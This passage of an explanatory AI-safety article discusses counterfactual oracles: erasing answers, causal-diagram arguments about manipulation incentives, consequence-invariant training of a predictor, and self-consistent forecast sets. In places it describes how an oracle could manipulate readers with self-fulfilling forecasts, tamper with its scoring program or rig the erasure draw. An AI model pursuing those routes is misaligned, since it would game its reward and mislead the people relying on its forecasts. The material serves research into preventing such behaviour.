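The same post points out that the oracle must not influence the outcome used for scoring, but that people may see the question. The erased value therefore includes any effect of asking it. If word gets out that a regulator has asked an oracle about a particular bank, depositors may worry and withdraw their money before there is any answer to read. They would do the same in an episode with an erasure, so the oracle's estimate should include those withdrawals.

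### Choosing which world to ask about

Hiding the answer is only one way to remove its influence. Rubi and Johannes compare a world where nobody reads the answer with worlds where this oracle doesn't exist, where nobody can build an oracle, and where a simple forecaster with fixed answers replaces the oracle. The answers for these worlds can differ a good deal, as in the example of the company with an erased profit of 10. Heitzig thinks a world where nobody reads the answer is the wrong one for somebody who has just read it.

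| World | Company's profit | Can designers create it at random and score answers in it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer hidden, and nobody reacts to the gap | 10 | Yes, by erasing answers |
| This oracle absent | Depends on what people consult instead | No, though older data may resemble it |
| No oracle possible | Depends on how different that world is | No |
| A fixed forecaster always publishes 12.5 | 14.5 | Yes, by swapping answers |

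When the answer is hidden, the rest of the world stays as it is, so people still expect an answer and may react when none appears. Suppose Alice sees a blank screen and hires an analyst, who publishes a forecast of 8, and people respond to it as they would to the oracle's. The company then makes 7 + 4.8 = 11.8, and if Alice does this in every erased episode, the oracle will learn to answer 11.8. Armstrong therefore advises her not to ask again until the matter is settled and the oracle has been scored.

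A blank can also cause alarm. If depositors take a missing forecast as a bad sign, a bank that would otherwise have a 5% chance of failing might have an 8% chance in erased episodes, and the best answer becomes 0.08. This makes the estimate less useful for judging how likely the bank is to fail if undisturbed. It doesn't give the oracle a reason to manipulate anyone, because depositors see the same blank whatever the oracle answered.

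Designers should also make sure the software shows an erased answer differently from a forecast of zero. If it displayed an erased answer as "0" and people believed it, the company would make 7, and the oracle would learn to answer 7.

Holtman proposes an oracle that doesn't require erasing any answers. The designers give it a model of the world, then edit the model so that the people in it always see a blank screen. The oracle picks the answer that would score best in the edited model and displays it in the real world. But the model has to predict how people behave in front of a blank screen, and if every real question gets an answer, the data contain no examples. Holtman interprets random erasures as a form of exploration that supplies these examples. He also suggests using past occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since they would have learned as little about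 the present question as from a blank screen. This reduces the need for erasures but, unlike random erasure, relies on the designers to judge which questions are unrelated.

Rubi and Johannes point out that in a world without this particular oracle, people would still want an answer and would have a reason to build another oracle and ask it. Designers can't use a lottery to sample this world either, because an oracle has to exist to give the answer they want to score. Data from before the oracle was built come from a world without it, but they are out of date.

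Ruling out all oracles in the imagined world removes the temptation to build a replacement. Rubi and Johannes consider this the safer choice, but they know of no way to train for it. They also find it hard to say what the rule would exclude, since ordinary trading software already makes forecasts that move markets, and people can inflate an asset bubble without any software. Answers also become less useful as the imagined world differs more from the real one. In their example, a world without any AI might still produce useful research on AI safety, but it would not produce good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI.

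Their remaining suggestion is to have the oracle predict what would happen if people instead received the harmless output of a much simpler forecaster, whose answers are fixed in advance. In the company example, this forecaster might always publish 12.5, the average erased profit. The company whose erased profit is 10 would then make 7 + 7.5 = 14.5, which is the oracle's best answer.

Designers could train for this world with the same lottery. In 1 episode out of 100, they would publish the simple forecaster's number in place of the oracle's, then score the hidden answer against the outcome. The derivation still works, because the oracle's answer has no effect on the outcome in any scored episode. People would receive a forecast every time, so they would have no gap to notice or fill. However, they would have to trust the substitute as much as the oracle's forecast, which probably means not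 telling them which one they had received. Occasionally, someone would make a decision based on a number that the designers knew to be crude. The oracle must also have no influence over the choice of substitute, since it could use that influence to affect the outcomes on which it is scored.

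## The causal argument that the incentive to manipulate disappears

The derivation of the best answer shows that manipulating people does not improve a counterfactual oracle's score. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind and at Oxford reach the same conclusion with very little arithmetic. They draw a diagram of what affects what, then look for a path by which manipulation could improve the score.

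Their drawings are called causal influence diagrams. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for the reward the decision-maker tries to maximise, and a circle for anything else that matters. An arrow from one shape to another means that changing the first could change the second. A dotted arrow into the square shows what the decision-maker knows when it chooses.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw an ordinary oracle with a square for the answer, a diamond for the reward, and circles for the question and the state of the world. A dotted arrow runs from the question to the answer. The question, the answer and the world each have an arrow to the reward, because the reward depends on whether the answer to that question matches what happens. The last arrow runs from the answer to the world, because people read the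 answer and act on it.

The oracle can therefore raise its reward along the direct arrow from answer to reward, by describing the world better, or along the route that passes through the world, by changing the world to fit the answer. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that a decision-maker can have an incentive to control some part of the world only if there is a route of the second kind, with arrows leading from its decision to that part and from there to its reward. This holds whatever the probabilities and rewards are.

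The 2019 version of the rule required only the part of the causal path that runs from the world to the reward. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that this counts too many things as incentives. Under that rule, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if no move could bring that about.

The first bank example shows what the newer definition measures. An ordinary oracle answers 0.99, which starts a run and has an expected squared error of 0.0099. Suppose the scoring program still compares 0.99 with the outcome, but depositors behave as if they had read 0.05. The bank then has only a 5% chance of failing, and the expected squared error rises to 0.9311. The oracle has an incentive to control the bank if, under every best strategy, there is some other answer that would change the expected reward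 if depositors responded to it while the original answer was still scored.

A route in the diagram makes an incentive possible without guaranteeing it, and it doesn't show the incentive's strength or direction. The same diagram applies to an oracle scored by squared error, which gains from a bank run, and to one given a large enough bonus for the bank's survival, which gains by avoiding a run.

### Two copies of the world

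Everitt, Kumar and colleagues diagram the counterfactual oracle with two copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual world, but nobody reads it in the other copy, which is drawn with dashed outlines. The bank, its depositors and the economy start out the same in both.

In the causal diagram, the answer still affects the actual world, but the actual world no longer affects the reward. The reward depends on the counterfactual world (dashed), which the answer can't affect because nobody reads it there. The answer can therefore influence the reward only through the direct arrow between them, and the oracle gains through that arrow by being accurate.

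The swap test gives the same result. The counterfactual oracle answers 0.05 about the first bank, with an expected squared error of 0.0475. If depositors in the actual world behaved as if they had read 0.99, the bank would almost certainly fail. The expected error would still be 0.0475, because the reward depends on the other bank.

Designers can't observe both the world where people read the answer and the world where nobody does in one episode. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues therefore diagram the training procedure separately, with one diagram for each result of the random draw that decides whether the answer is read. In read mode, people read the answer and the reward is zero. In reward mode, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later gives the oracle a reward of 1 if the answer was correct and −1 if it was not.

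| Arrow | Ordinary oracle | Read mode | Reward mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer to world | Yes | Yes | No |
| World to reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answer to reward | Yes | No | Yes |

Under the 2019 definition, the oracle in reward mode still has an incentive to influence the world but has no means of doing so. Under the later definition it has no incentive in either mode.

Merging the two modes into one diagram, with the draw as an extra circle, misleadingly suggests a route for manipulation. The merged diagram contains both the arrow from answer to world and the arrow from world to reward, but the two arrows never operate in the same episode. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method, which works poorly when one event determines the structure of the rest of the diagram.

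Splitting the outcome in two fixes the problem. As before, F₁ is the value the quantity takes if the answer is erased, and F₀ is the value it takes if people read it. The score counts only in erased episodes, where F equals F₁, so

R = I_E S(F, o) = I_E S(F₁, o).

The reward no longer depends on F₀, which the answer affects, but it still depends on F₁, which the answer doesn't affect. The twin diagram, with the draw added, therefore accurately shows what the training procedure rewards.

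These diagrams assume that the oracle pursues the reward they show, though training may not produce such an oracle. They also assume that it reasons about what its answer causes. An oracle that treated its answer as evidence about the world would need a separate analysis.

### Erasure inside the model

Holtman's oracle, which needs no real erasures, breaks the route inside the system's own calculations. Holtman uses one diagram for the real world, where the system acts and collects records, and another for a "planning world", which the system simulates to choose an answer. The planning world is the edited model in which people always see a blank screen.

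The oracle chooses its answer to maximise reward in the planning world, where the answer affects the reward but not the people. The answer does affect people in the real world, but the oracle isn't choosing it to maximise any reward there.

A design that uses real erasures needs a fair draw, a secure box and a trustworthy source of outcomes, and it sometimes leaves Alice without an answer. Holtman's oracle gives her an answer every time, but its designers need a model they can edit, and they have to know where the displayed answer enters it. This is simple if they built the system around an explicit model, and much harder if one large network makes all the predictions.

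The planning world could also be wrong about blank screens. Suppose the oracle has only seen people respond to forecasts, and its model treats a blank screen like a forecast of 12.5. A company that would really make 10 if the answer were erased then makes 7 + 7.5 = 14.5 in the planning world, so the oracle answers 14.5. People read this, and the company makes 15.7. Since nobody hides any answers, the records contain no data that would correct this mistake. An oracle trained on real erasures would have a squared error of 20.25 each time it answered 14.5 in an erased episode, and training would push it towards 10.

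A faulty model makes Holtman's oracle inaccurate, but it doesn't bring back the incentive to manipulate. In the planning world, people see a blank screen whichever answer the oracle considers, so no answer can get a higher reward by influencing what they do.

Leaks are a greater problem for real erasures. If an employee sometimes sees an erased answer and passes it on, the answer can affect the outcome used to score the oracle. The resulting incentive may be weak. In the company example, if 5% of erased answers leak and people respond to them as usual, the best answer rises only from 10 to about 10.06. For the first bank, about 96% of erased answers would have to leak before the oracle could improve its score by starting a run. A leak has no such effect on Holtman's oracle, because its planning world leaves out all the answer's effects.

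Holtman doesn't present planning worlds as a guarantee. He argues that for any system that learns from experience in a complex environment, someone can describe an unlikely but possible failure in which a mistaken model leads to harm. He recommends several independent safeguards.

### Influence without an incentive

The causal argument is about why the oracle chooses an answer. The answer can still have effects, including harmful ones. When the oracle forecasts a profit of 10 and the company makes 13, the answer has raised the profit by 3, but the oracle didn't choose 10 to raise the profit and gains nothing from the increase. Everitt, Carey and colleagues exclude such side effects from their definition of an incentive, even when every best strategy produces them.

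The oracle's answer can still have disastrous side effects. A weaker bank might have a 55% chance of failing if nobody reads a forecast, but a 99% chance if any forecast of 50% or more is published. The counterfactual oracle would answer 0.55. Depositors would read this and rush to withdraw their money, and the bank would very probably fail. The oracle had no incentive to cause or avoid the run.

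According to *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), such arguments need the part of the world being protected to be stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. The paper calls part of the world manipulable if deliberate action can easily harm it. A puzzle box is both, because pressure in the right places opens it, but someone could use it as a mallet without opening it. Removing the incentive to manipulate protects stable things like the puzzle box, but not the weaker bank, which an honest forecast can bring down.

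They tested this in a simulation of content recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks chose articles for users, and each user became more interested in whatever kind of article the system showed them. At regular intervals, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst. In one version, the researchers calculated the scores as if users' tastes had never changed, so a network couldn't improve its score by making tastes more predictable. This resembles scoring an oracle against a world its answer hasn't affected.

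Over 100 runs, users' tastes still drifted, but less than under ordinary scoring and with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even networks that chose articles at random caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing users the same topics. The result shows that a system can steadily affect people without any incentive to do so. It isn't an estimate of what real recommenders do, because the researchers had built the drift into the simulation.

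Such effects can also follow a pattern. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the content a user finds most interesting might also be the most likely to radicalise them. If so, a recommender optimised only to interest users would radicalise them as reliably as one optimised to do so. Similarly, an oracle that reports erased values publishes its most alarming numbers about the weakest banks, which may be the least able to survive a scare.

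### Tampering with the scorer

A causal diagram can rule out only routes through the variables it includes. If the scoring program is included as a variable, there is a route from the answer through the program to the reward. This route is active in exactly the episodes that are scored, so erasure can't remove it. Armstrong and O'Rourke deal with this by assuming that nothing can manipulate the program.

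Everitt, Ortega and colleagues give an example of how such an assumption can fail. In *Super Mario World*, the right sequence of ordinary moves can make the game run arbitrary code. An AI playing for points could in principle use this to change its score without playing well. Limiting the oracle's answer to a single number makes such an attack much harder but doesn't rule it out. Holtman's oracle doesn't send its answer to a scoring machine in the outside world, but a mistake in the formula it uses to compare answers could still lead it to favour a bad one.

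### Influencing the draw

The draw also has an arrow to the reward. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls an event "unriggable" if nothing an agent does can change its probability. It proves that an agent that receives a fixed reward whenever such an event happens, and its usual reward otherwise, behaves as if the event were impossible. For a counterfactual oracle, the event is that people read the answer, and the fixed reward is zero. Any other fixed reward would produce the same answers.

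If the agent can affect the event, the size of the reward matters. The paper gives the example of a robot at a concert that hands out wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink, and later earns a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Half the visitors are adults, and appearance indicates age correctly two times in three. In 1% of cases, a person checks the visitor's age, corrects any mistake and deducts a point for it. The robot expects about 0.50 points per visitor if it goes by appearance, and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband.

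For the oracle, let e be the probability of erasure, s the expected score of its best answer when erased, and c the payment when people read the answer. The expected reward is

es + (1 − e)c = c + e(s − c).

If the oracle can't change e, it can only try to make s as high as possible, which means giving the best estimate. If it can change e, it gains from more erasures when s is greater than c and from fewer when s is less than c. With c at zero, as in the original design, three scoring rules give these results for the first bank:

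| Score when erased | Best answer | Expected score | Preferred result of the draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −(F − o)² | 0.05 | −0.0475 | No erasure |
| 2oF − o² | 0.05 | 0.0025 | Erasure |
| 1 − (F − o)² | 0.05 | 0.9525 | Erasure |

Negative squared error is never positive, so an oracle scored this way prefers no erasure whenever the outcome is at all uncertain. Adding 1 to the score reverses that preference without changing the best answer.

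In theory, adding the right constant to the score would remove the preference. For the question about the first bank, a constant of 0.0475 would make the oracle indifferent to the draw. But with the same constant, the expected score for a bank with a 60% chance of failing would be −0.24 + 0.0475 = −0.1925, and the oracle would again prefer no erasure. The right constant is the variance of the outcome given erasure. It differs from question to question, and the designers would have to know it in advance.

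The two preferences lead to different failures. An oracle that prevents every erasure gets zero whatever it writes, so it has no reason to be accurate, yet Alice reads all its answers. An oracle that causes an erasure every time shows her only blank screens, which is useless but easy to notice and probably safer. But adding 1 also makes tampering far more rewarding. If erasures normally happen 1 time in 100, an oracle with the first rule gains 0.000475 per episode by preventing them, while an oracle with the third rule gains about 0.943 by making them certain.

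The oracle would need some way to affect the draw. For example, if a program picked its random numbers using the time at which the oracle finished, the oracle could influence the result by answering a little sooner or later. Generating the numbers with a separate physical device would prevent this. The designers could also make the draw before the oracle starts and keep the result sealed. The answer then can't affect the draw, but the oracle might find out the result.

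## The view that safety must come from a predictor with no stake in outcomes

Erasing answers keeps an oracle from raising its score by influencing people. It does much less about an oracle that has goals besides its score, because asking a counterfactual question won't stop it from choosing a reply that serves those goals. Some researchers would therefore rather work on the predictor itself. If a system has no interest in how the world turns out, people can ask it about the world in which they read its answer without giving it a reason to manipulate them.

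As with an oracle that values release after shutdown, a slight outside interest matters most when erasures are rare. In the company example, suppose training has left the oracle with a mild liking for high profits, so that it would accept 0.1 more squared error in return for one more unit of profit. Erasures happen 1 time in 100, the erased profit is 10, and publishing a forecast o leads to a profit of 7 + 0.6o. Leaving out terms that o can't affect, the oracle now maximises

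−0.01(10 − o)² + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.6o.

The oracle's best answer is about 13 instead of 10, and the company makes 14.8 once people read the answer. If erasures happened half the time, the same preference would raise the answer only to 10.03.

A predictor with no stake in outcomes would also suit jobs in which almost every answer has effects. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to use one as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems are about to do, for example by estimating whether running a piece of code would pose a security risk. The guardrail's estimate decides whether the code runs, so its designers need the estimate to be honest even when it has consequences.

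### Counterfactual oracles and consequence-blind oracles

Rubi and Johannes introduced the term "consequence-blind" for an oracle that chooses its prediction without accounting for any connection between that prediction and the world. They call an oracle counterfactual if it predicts a world that its prediction can't influence, and they treat the erasure design as a special case. An oracle can have either property without the other, and a counterfactual oracle might also account for effects in one world but not the other.

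| World the oracle describes | Effects it considers when choosing an answer | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | Effects in the real world | It announces a bank run because a run is easy to predict |
| Real | None | It may still arrive at a self-fulfilling answer, though not on purpose |
| Counterfactual | Effects in the real world | It picks the answer that moves its readers |
| Counterfactual | Effects in the counterfactual world | It steers the imagined world towards something predictable |
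| Counterfactual | None | It has no reason to manipulate either world |

The oracle in the second row has an accurate model of the world, including the machine it runs on, but doesn't recognise that machine as itself. To forecast the company's profit, it has to predict what the machine will publish, so it models the machine's model of the machine, and so on. If it starts from 10, successive rounds give 13, 14.8 and 15.88, approaching the self-fulfilling answer of 17.5. Where several answers are self-fulfilling, nobody knows which one this process would reach. Rubi and Johannes still think it could be safer than an oracle that selects among them to serve an objective. The oracle could also cut the loop short by assuming that the machine publishes a simple default, like the fixed forecaster's 12.5. Rubi and Johannes regard the result as an imperfect prediction about the real world, but admit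 that the line between this and a counterfactual prediction is blurry.

Their party guest, who answers a question about Superman and Harry Potter to impress friends, belongs in the third row. An oracle could behave like this guest if it cared about its accuracy over all the questions it will ever answer. It would then gain from getting many easy questions in quick succession, and might distort a prediction about a counterfactual world to get people to ask them. An oracle that wanted to minimise its total error would gain if people stopped asking it questions.

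The fourth row covers imagined worlds that still contain some trace of the answer. Rubi and Johannes think an oracle that manipulates only such a world is less dangerous than the party guest, but still dangerous. They conclude that a counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one exactly to the extent that it is consequence-blind.

Whether the claim is right depends on what "blind" means. If a blind oracle is one that takes no account of its answers' effects, the claim is close to true by definition, and an oracle whose only objective is its score on erased answers is blind. But Rubi and Johannes also describe a blind oracle as one that doesn't know it exists in the real world, or doesn't know that its choice will influence anything. In that sense the claim is too strong, because Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle knows it has readers, yet if its only objective is its score, it gives the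 same answer as an oracle that doesn't know.

An oracle's ignorance that anybody reads its forecasts adds a margin of safety, because it also keeps the oracle from using them to pursue interests its designers never intended. An oracle that preferred high profits would still answer 10, since it would see no way to raise the profit.

### Changing the objective or changing the world model

It matters whether designers give an oracle a counterfactual objective or a world model that leaves out its own influence, because the two oracles can give different forecasts. Both answer 10 when asked what profit the company would make if the forecast were erased. If asked what the company will make after the forecast is published, the first would answer 13, but the second would still answer 10 because its world model assumes that the forecast reaches nobody.

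The second oracle's false belief might not last, though. Company records would show forecasts of 10 followed by profits of 13, and a capable learner would look for an explanation. Holtman's planning world avoids this problem, but only if designers can edit the system's model.

No one knows how to train for blindness directly, either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats it as the ideal solution to self-fulfilling prophecies, but calls the concept nebulous and considers it unclear whether realistic training would favour it. One of its suggestions is to aim for a "lonely" causal decision theory. A system using this theory considers only what its choice causes, and ignores any effect that runs through other agents' behaviour. A forecast affects a bank only through people who read it, so such a system would ignore that effect. However, controlling which decision theory a network learns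 seems extremely difficult, and a decision theory may not be the right way to describe how a predictor relates to its predictions.

A system can also behave as if it were blind, then stop doing so when engineers change the training procedure. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that the change can look harmless. In its test, a learner guesses two random numbers at every step, both with an average of zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But guessing just above 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error and removes all the randomness from the first number at the next step.

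Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a learner to reduce its current error, did not use this opportunity to make their own future easier. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although the measure of error was the same, learners now failed the test at high rates in some set-ups, because those that had made their own future easier looked better when the worst were replaced. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that they didn't benefit from their own changes, fixed the problem in this test but did not work well in a simulation of content recommendation.

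### Training towards a target that no answer can move

The Scientist AI programme tries to keep such signals out from the start. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. Most of the team works at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director.

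The designers first label the training data. They record direct measurements, program outputs and proofs as plain factual statements, and almost everything else as something that somebody said. If the internet filled with claims that the Earth is flat, a model trained to continue text would learn to repeat them, while a predictor trained on labelled data would mainly learn about the people who make them. Bengio and colleagues hope that labelling also works for goals. The predictor would have to explain why a person wrote about wanting power, without learning to write as that person did.

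The training target is a Bayesian posterior. The designers begin with a prior, P₀, which spreads probability over possible causal explanations of the world and gives less to explanations that take longer to describe. They then condition it on a fixed dataset of n records, Dₙ:

Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ).

The posterior weights each explanation by its prior probability and by how well it accounts for the data. If two explanations have equal weight, and a drug's risk is 90% under one and 10% under the other, the averaged estimate is 50%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* presents this averaging as a safety advantage, because ordinary training could settle on either explanation and produce a confident wrong answer.

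The prior and the data, Dₙ, determine the answer that the posterior, Pₙ, gives to every question. The predictor, Q, is a neural network that starts from random weights and learns by minimising a loss, J(Q), which is zero only when Q agrees with Pₙ on every question. Publishing a forecast about a bank can change what happens to the bank but not Dₙ, so it can't move the posterior's answer closer to the forecast.

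Bengio and colleagues train the predictor to answer questions about what would follow if a particular forecast were published, rather than trying to hide its influence from it. For the first bank, it should give a 5% chance of failure if people read 0.05 and a 99% chance if they read 0.99. When several answers are self-fulfilling, separate code that people can inspect selects which one to release. Fornasiere and colleagues credit Armstrong and O'Rourke with the idea behind these hypothetical training questions, but say getting accurate answers to them is still an open problem.

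### What consequence-invariant training forbids

Training is consequence-invariant if no training signal depends on the actual, predicted or desired consequences of deploying the predictor's answers. Bengio and colleagues apply this condition to the loss, the rule for updating the network, and the rule for choosing among checkpoints, which are versions of the network saved during training.

This excludes reinforcement learning that rewards a predictor for later outcomes, even good ones such as a bank's survival. It also excludes picking the checkpoint with the lowest error after deployment, which might look like ordinary quality control. Suppose two checkpoints do equally well on old data, but in deployment one publishes 0.05 for the first bank and the other publishes 0.99, which causes a run. Over many such banks, the checkpoint that publishes 0.05 has a mean squared error of 0.0475, and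 the one that publishes 0.99 has an error of 0.0099. Engineers who pick the more accurate checkpoint will therefore pick the one that causes runs, although no training step rewarded it for causing them. They must choose using measurements on the fixed data instead.

The rule still lets the predictor learn to forecast consequences. Designers may also add later events, including the effects of its own forecasts, to a larger dataset for a new training run. That run treats the events as facts to explain, without rewarding or penalizing the predictor for any it caused.

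Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition, based on symmetry. Imagine relabelling possible futures in a way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss. If σ is a relabelling of this kind, σQ is the predictor with its answers relabelled to match. The loss must then satisfy

J(σQ) = J(Q),

and each training step must treat the two predictors alike. A training process that favoured one future over an equally probable one would break this symmetry.

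Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by 1 at every step. The chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling, so a predictor could steer the number towards any value. Swapping up and down is a permitted relabelling, and a predictor that respects this symmetry must give forecasts at 3 and −3 that add up to 1. To steer towards 5, it would need a high forecast, say 0.7, at both 3 and −3, which the symmetry rules out. But it could forecast 0.3 at 3 and 0.7 at −3, which would steer the number towards zero. They acknowledge this gap, and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which they don't analyse.

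They impose the symmetry on the training process rather than on every intermediate predictor, because a half-trained network will make lopsided errors by accident. They also say the symmetry is hard to certify from a system's behaviour, and they leave its exact relation to the plain-language rule for future work.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training with finite computing power will stop at a predictor that only approximates the posterior, and some approximations could be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability that training produces a dangerous one.

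The designers choose a harmful event, H, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates to calculate how much the release would raise the log-odds of H, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of H. It withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold. A predictor that underestimates harm could therefore get its own answers past the guardrail. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a second threshold, compared with never answering. The posterior Pₙ supplies the probabilities for this comparison, so a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't count.

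Next, they sort predictors into narrow bands with similar losses and define two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's weights are random, before training.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction, in any band and at any step.

The theorem is that, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

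In each band, the dangerous fraction is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so afterward it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed that limit either. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band before training, and training raises that fraction by at most a factor of a thousand, the overall probability is at most one in a million.

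Bengio and colleagues prove this inequality assuming that a finite C_bad exists, but they don't prove that either factor is small. If the fraction is one in a billion and training can multiply it by a billion, the bound is 1 and gives no protection.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users before severe harm followed. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure depends on it, and a network that underrates slow psychological damage in general could make all 10,000 errors because of that one flaw. If 1%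 of the networks in some band had the flaw, R_shell would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors lie in directions where a network can vary widely with little effect on its loss.

The case for a small C_bad rests on consequence-invariance. If training gets no signal about consequences, it could favour dangerous predictors only through accidental correlations, for instance if they had unusual gradients. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by checking whether such features predict which networks are dangerous. They could also search for dangerous predictors within a band. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't establish it. Nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell directly.

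The guardrail assesses one answer at a time, so many small permitted increases in risk could add up, even with a perfect match to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues must therefore also assume that the posterior itself stays within the overall limit.

According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small under clearly stated conditions. Those conditions include the two factors being small, so the theorem can't be evidence that they are. The announcement also says that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built around the predictor. The design is also incomplete, since the paper sets requirements for labelling the data but doesn't give an algorithm that meets them.

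### Hiding answers or fixing the data

Erasure and consequence-invariant training both stop an answer from affecting its own training signal. With erasure, designers hide the answer while they wait for the outcome. With consequence-invariant training, the Scientist AI's designers close the dataset before anyone reads the predictor's answers, so the banks in it have already failed or survived.

A closed dataset spares Alice the blank screens, but it goes out of date between training runs, and a predictor trained on it may behave differently once people read its answers. Erasures supply fresh outcomes, but they hide only one answer at a time. A forecast that Alice read in January may affect the profit that the oracle is scored on in an erased episode in June. If engineers keep whichever oracle has the best record over the year, they could reward this influence, much as Krueger and colleagues'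 procedure did. Within a single training run on a closed dataset, the predictor's answers can't affect the outcomes it is scored on.

The best defense of erasure is that it works even if the oracle seeks reward, which is Armstrong and O'Rourke's worst case. Bengio and colleagues instead hope that training won't produce a system with goals at all, and they rely on two factors that nobody can calculate. The designers of a counterfactual oracle set the probability of erasure themselves and can check every line of the derivation. If the oracle turns out to care about its score, it has a reason to be accurate.

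Training on erased episodes can also weaken stray interests. The oracle that answers 13 because it favours high profits has a squared error of about 9 in each of those episodes, so training would push its answer back towards 10. This correction is weaker for an interest that rarely affects the oracle's answers. If an oracle gives one manipulative answer in 10,000, and erasures happen 1 time in 100, there is a 99% chance that people read that answer and no program scores it.

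Even so, erasure still depends on assumptions about training too, because training has to produce an oracle that pursues only its score in the current episode. Rubi and Johannes find it plausible that many training procedures would produce this short-sightedness by default, but they say that current methods can neither guarantee it nor test for it.

Designers can combine the two approaches. Heitzig notes that researchers in the Scientist AI programme have suggested questions that assume the answer is deleted. Designers could also record the outcomes of erased episodes and include them in the next fixed dataset. The predictor would then have real examples of what companies make when nobody reads a forecast, and engineers would still be barred from selecting the predictor for the effects of forecasts that people did read.

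## The view that an answer should hold in the world where it is read

Heitzig objects to counterfactual oracles because anyone who reads the answer knows that its condition is false. Suppose a founder asks an oracle about her startup and gets the reply "a 40% chance of success if nobody reads this". In Heitzig's worked example, publishing a forecast of 0.4 lowers the startup's chance of success to 0.31, so the oracle's estimate no longer applies once the founder has read it.

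Heitzig accepts that answers have influence, since people consult an oracle to be informed and information changes what they do. He is concerned about self-referential questions, which ask what will happen given that people read this very answer. When such a question has several correct answers, the oracle could learn to influence what happens through whatever rule it uses to pick one. A counterfactual oracle has to set these questions aside, but Heitzig wants an oracle to answer them.

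### The erased value as a baseline

Defenders of the erased value can reply that they never offered it as a forecast of the world where people read it. One reason to want such an answer, according to Holtman, is that people who ask an oracle about future risks hope its predictions will become self-negating prophecies.

In the rescue example, the answer of 0.60 is wrong about the regulator's world once she steps in, but she acted because she learned from it what would happen if she did nothing. No single published forecast could have been right about the world in which she read it.

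This reply is less helpful to the founder. Her investors have read the forecast, so to get from 0.4 to an estimate for her own world she would have to know how they respond, and she can't learn that from the erased value. Labelling the value as a baseline keeps her from being misled but doesn't answer her question.

### Reporting a set that survives its own publication

Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities, such as "between 0.1 and 0.4", so he extends the reaction function from single numbers to sets. r(C) is the probability of the event once people have read the set C. If C contains a single number p, r(C) is the original r(p). If C is empty, the oracle has told people nothing, and r(∅) is the no-information baseline.

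An obvious requirement is that r(C) should lie in C, but the range from 0 to 1 always passes that test. Heitzig asks for more. He takes every part C′ of the reported set, including the empty one, and collects the reactions:

T(C) = { r(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

A reported set C is strongly self-consistent if T(C) = C. Every reaction to any part of the report then falls within the report, so it holds even for readers who take in only part of it. Every number in the report must also be the reaction to some part of it, so the oracle cannot pad its answer. In the startup example, no report can push the chance of success below 0.05 or above 0.95, so the range from 0 to 1 is not strongly self-consistent.

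T is monotone because it uses all the parts. A larger set has every part that a smaller one has, so if C ⊆ D, then T(C) ⊆ T(D). By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a monotone operator on a collection like this one has a least fixed point, meaning a set with T(C) = C that lies inside every other such set.

To prove this, let L be the intersection of all sets C for which T(C) ⊆ C. There is at least one such set, the interval from 0 to 1. For each C, L ⊆ C, so T(L) ⊆ T(C) ⊆ C. Since this is true of every such C, T(L) ⊆ L. Applying T to both sides gives T(T(L)) ⊆ T(L), so T(L) is itself one of the sets C, and L ⊆ T(L). Hence T(L) = L.

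The oracle reports L, which always contains the baseline because the empty set is part of every report. If nobody responds to forecasts, L contains one number, the ordinary forecast.

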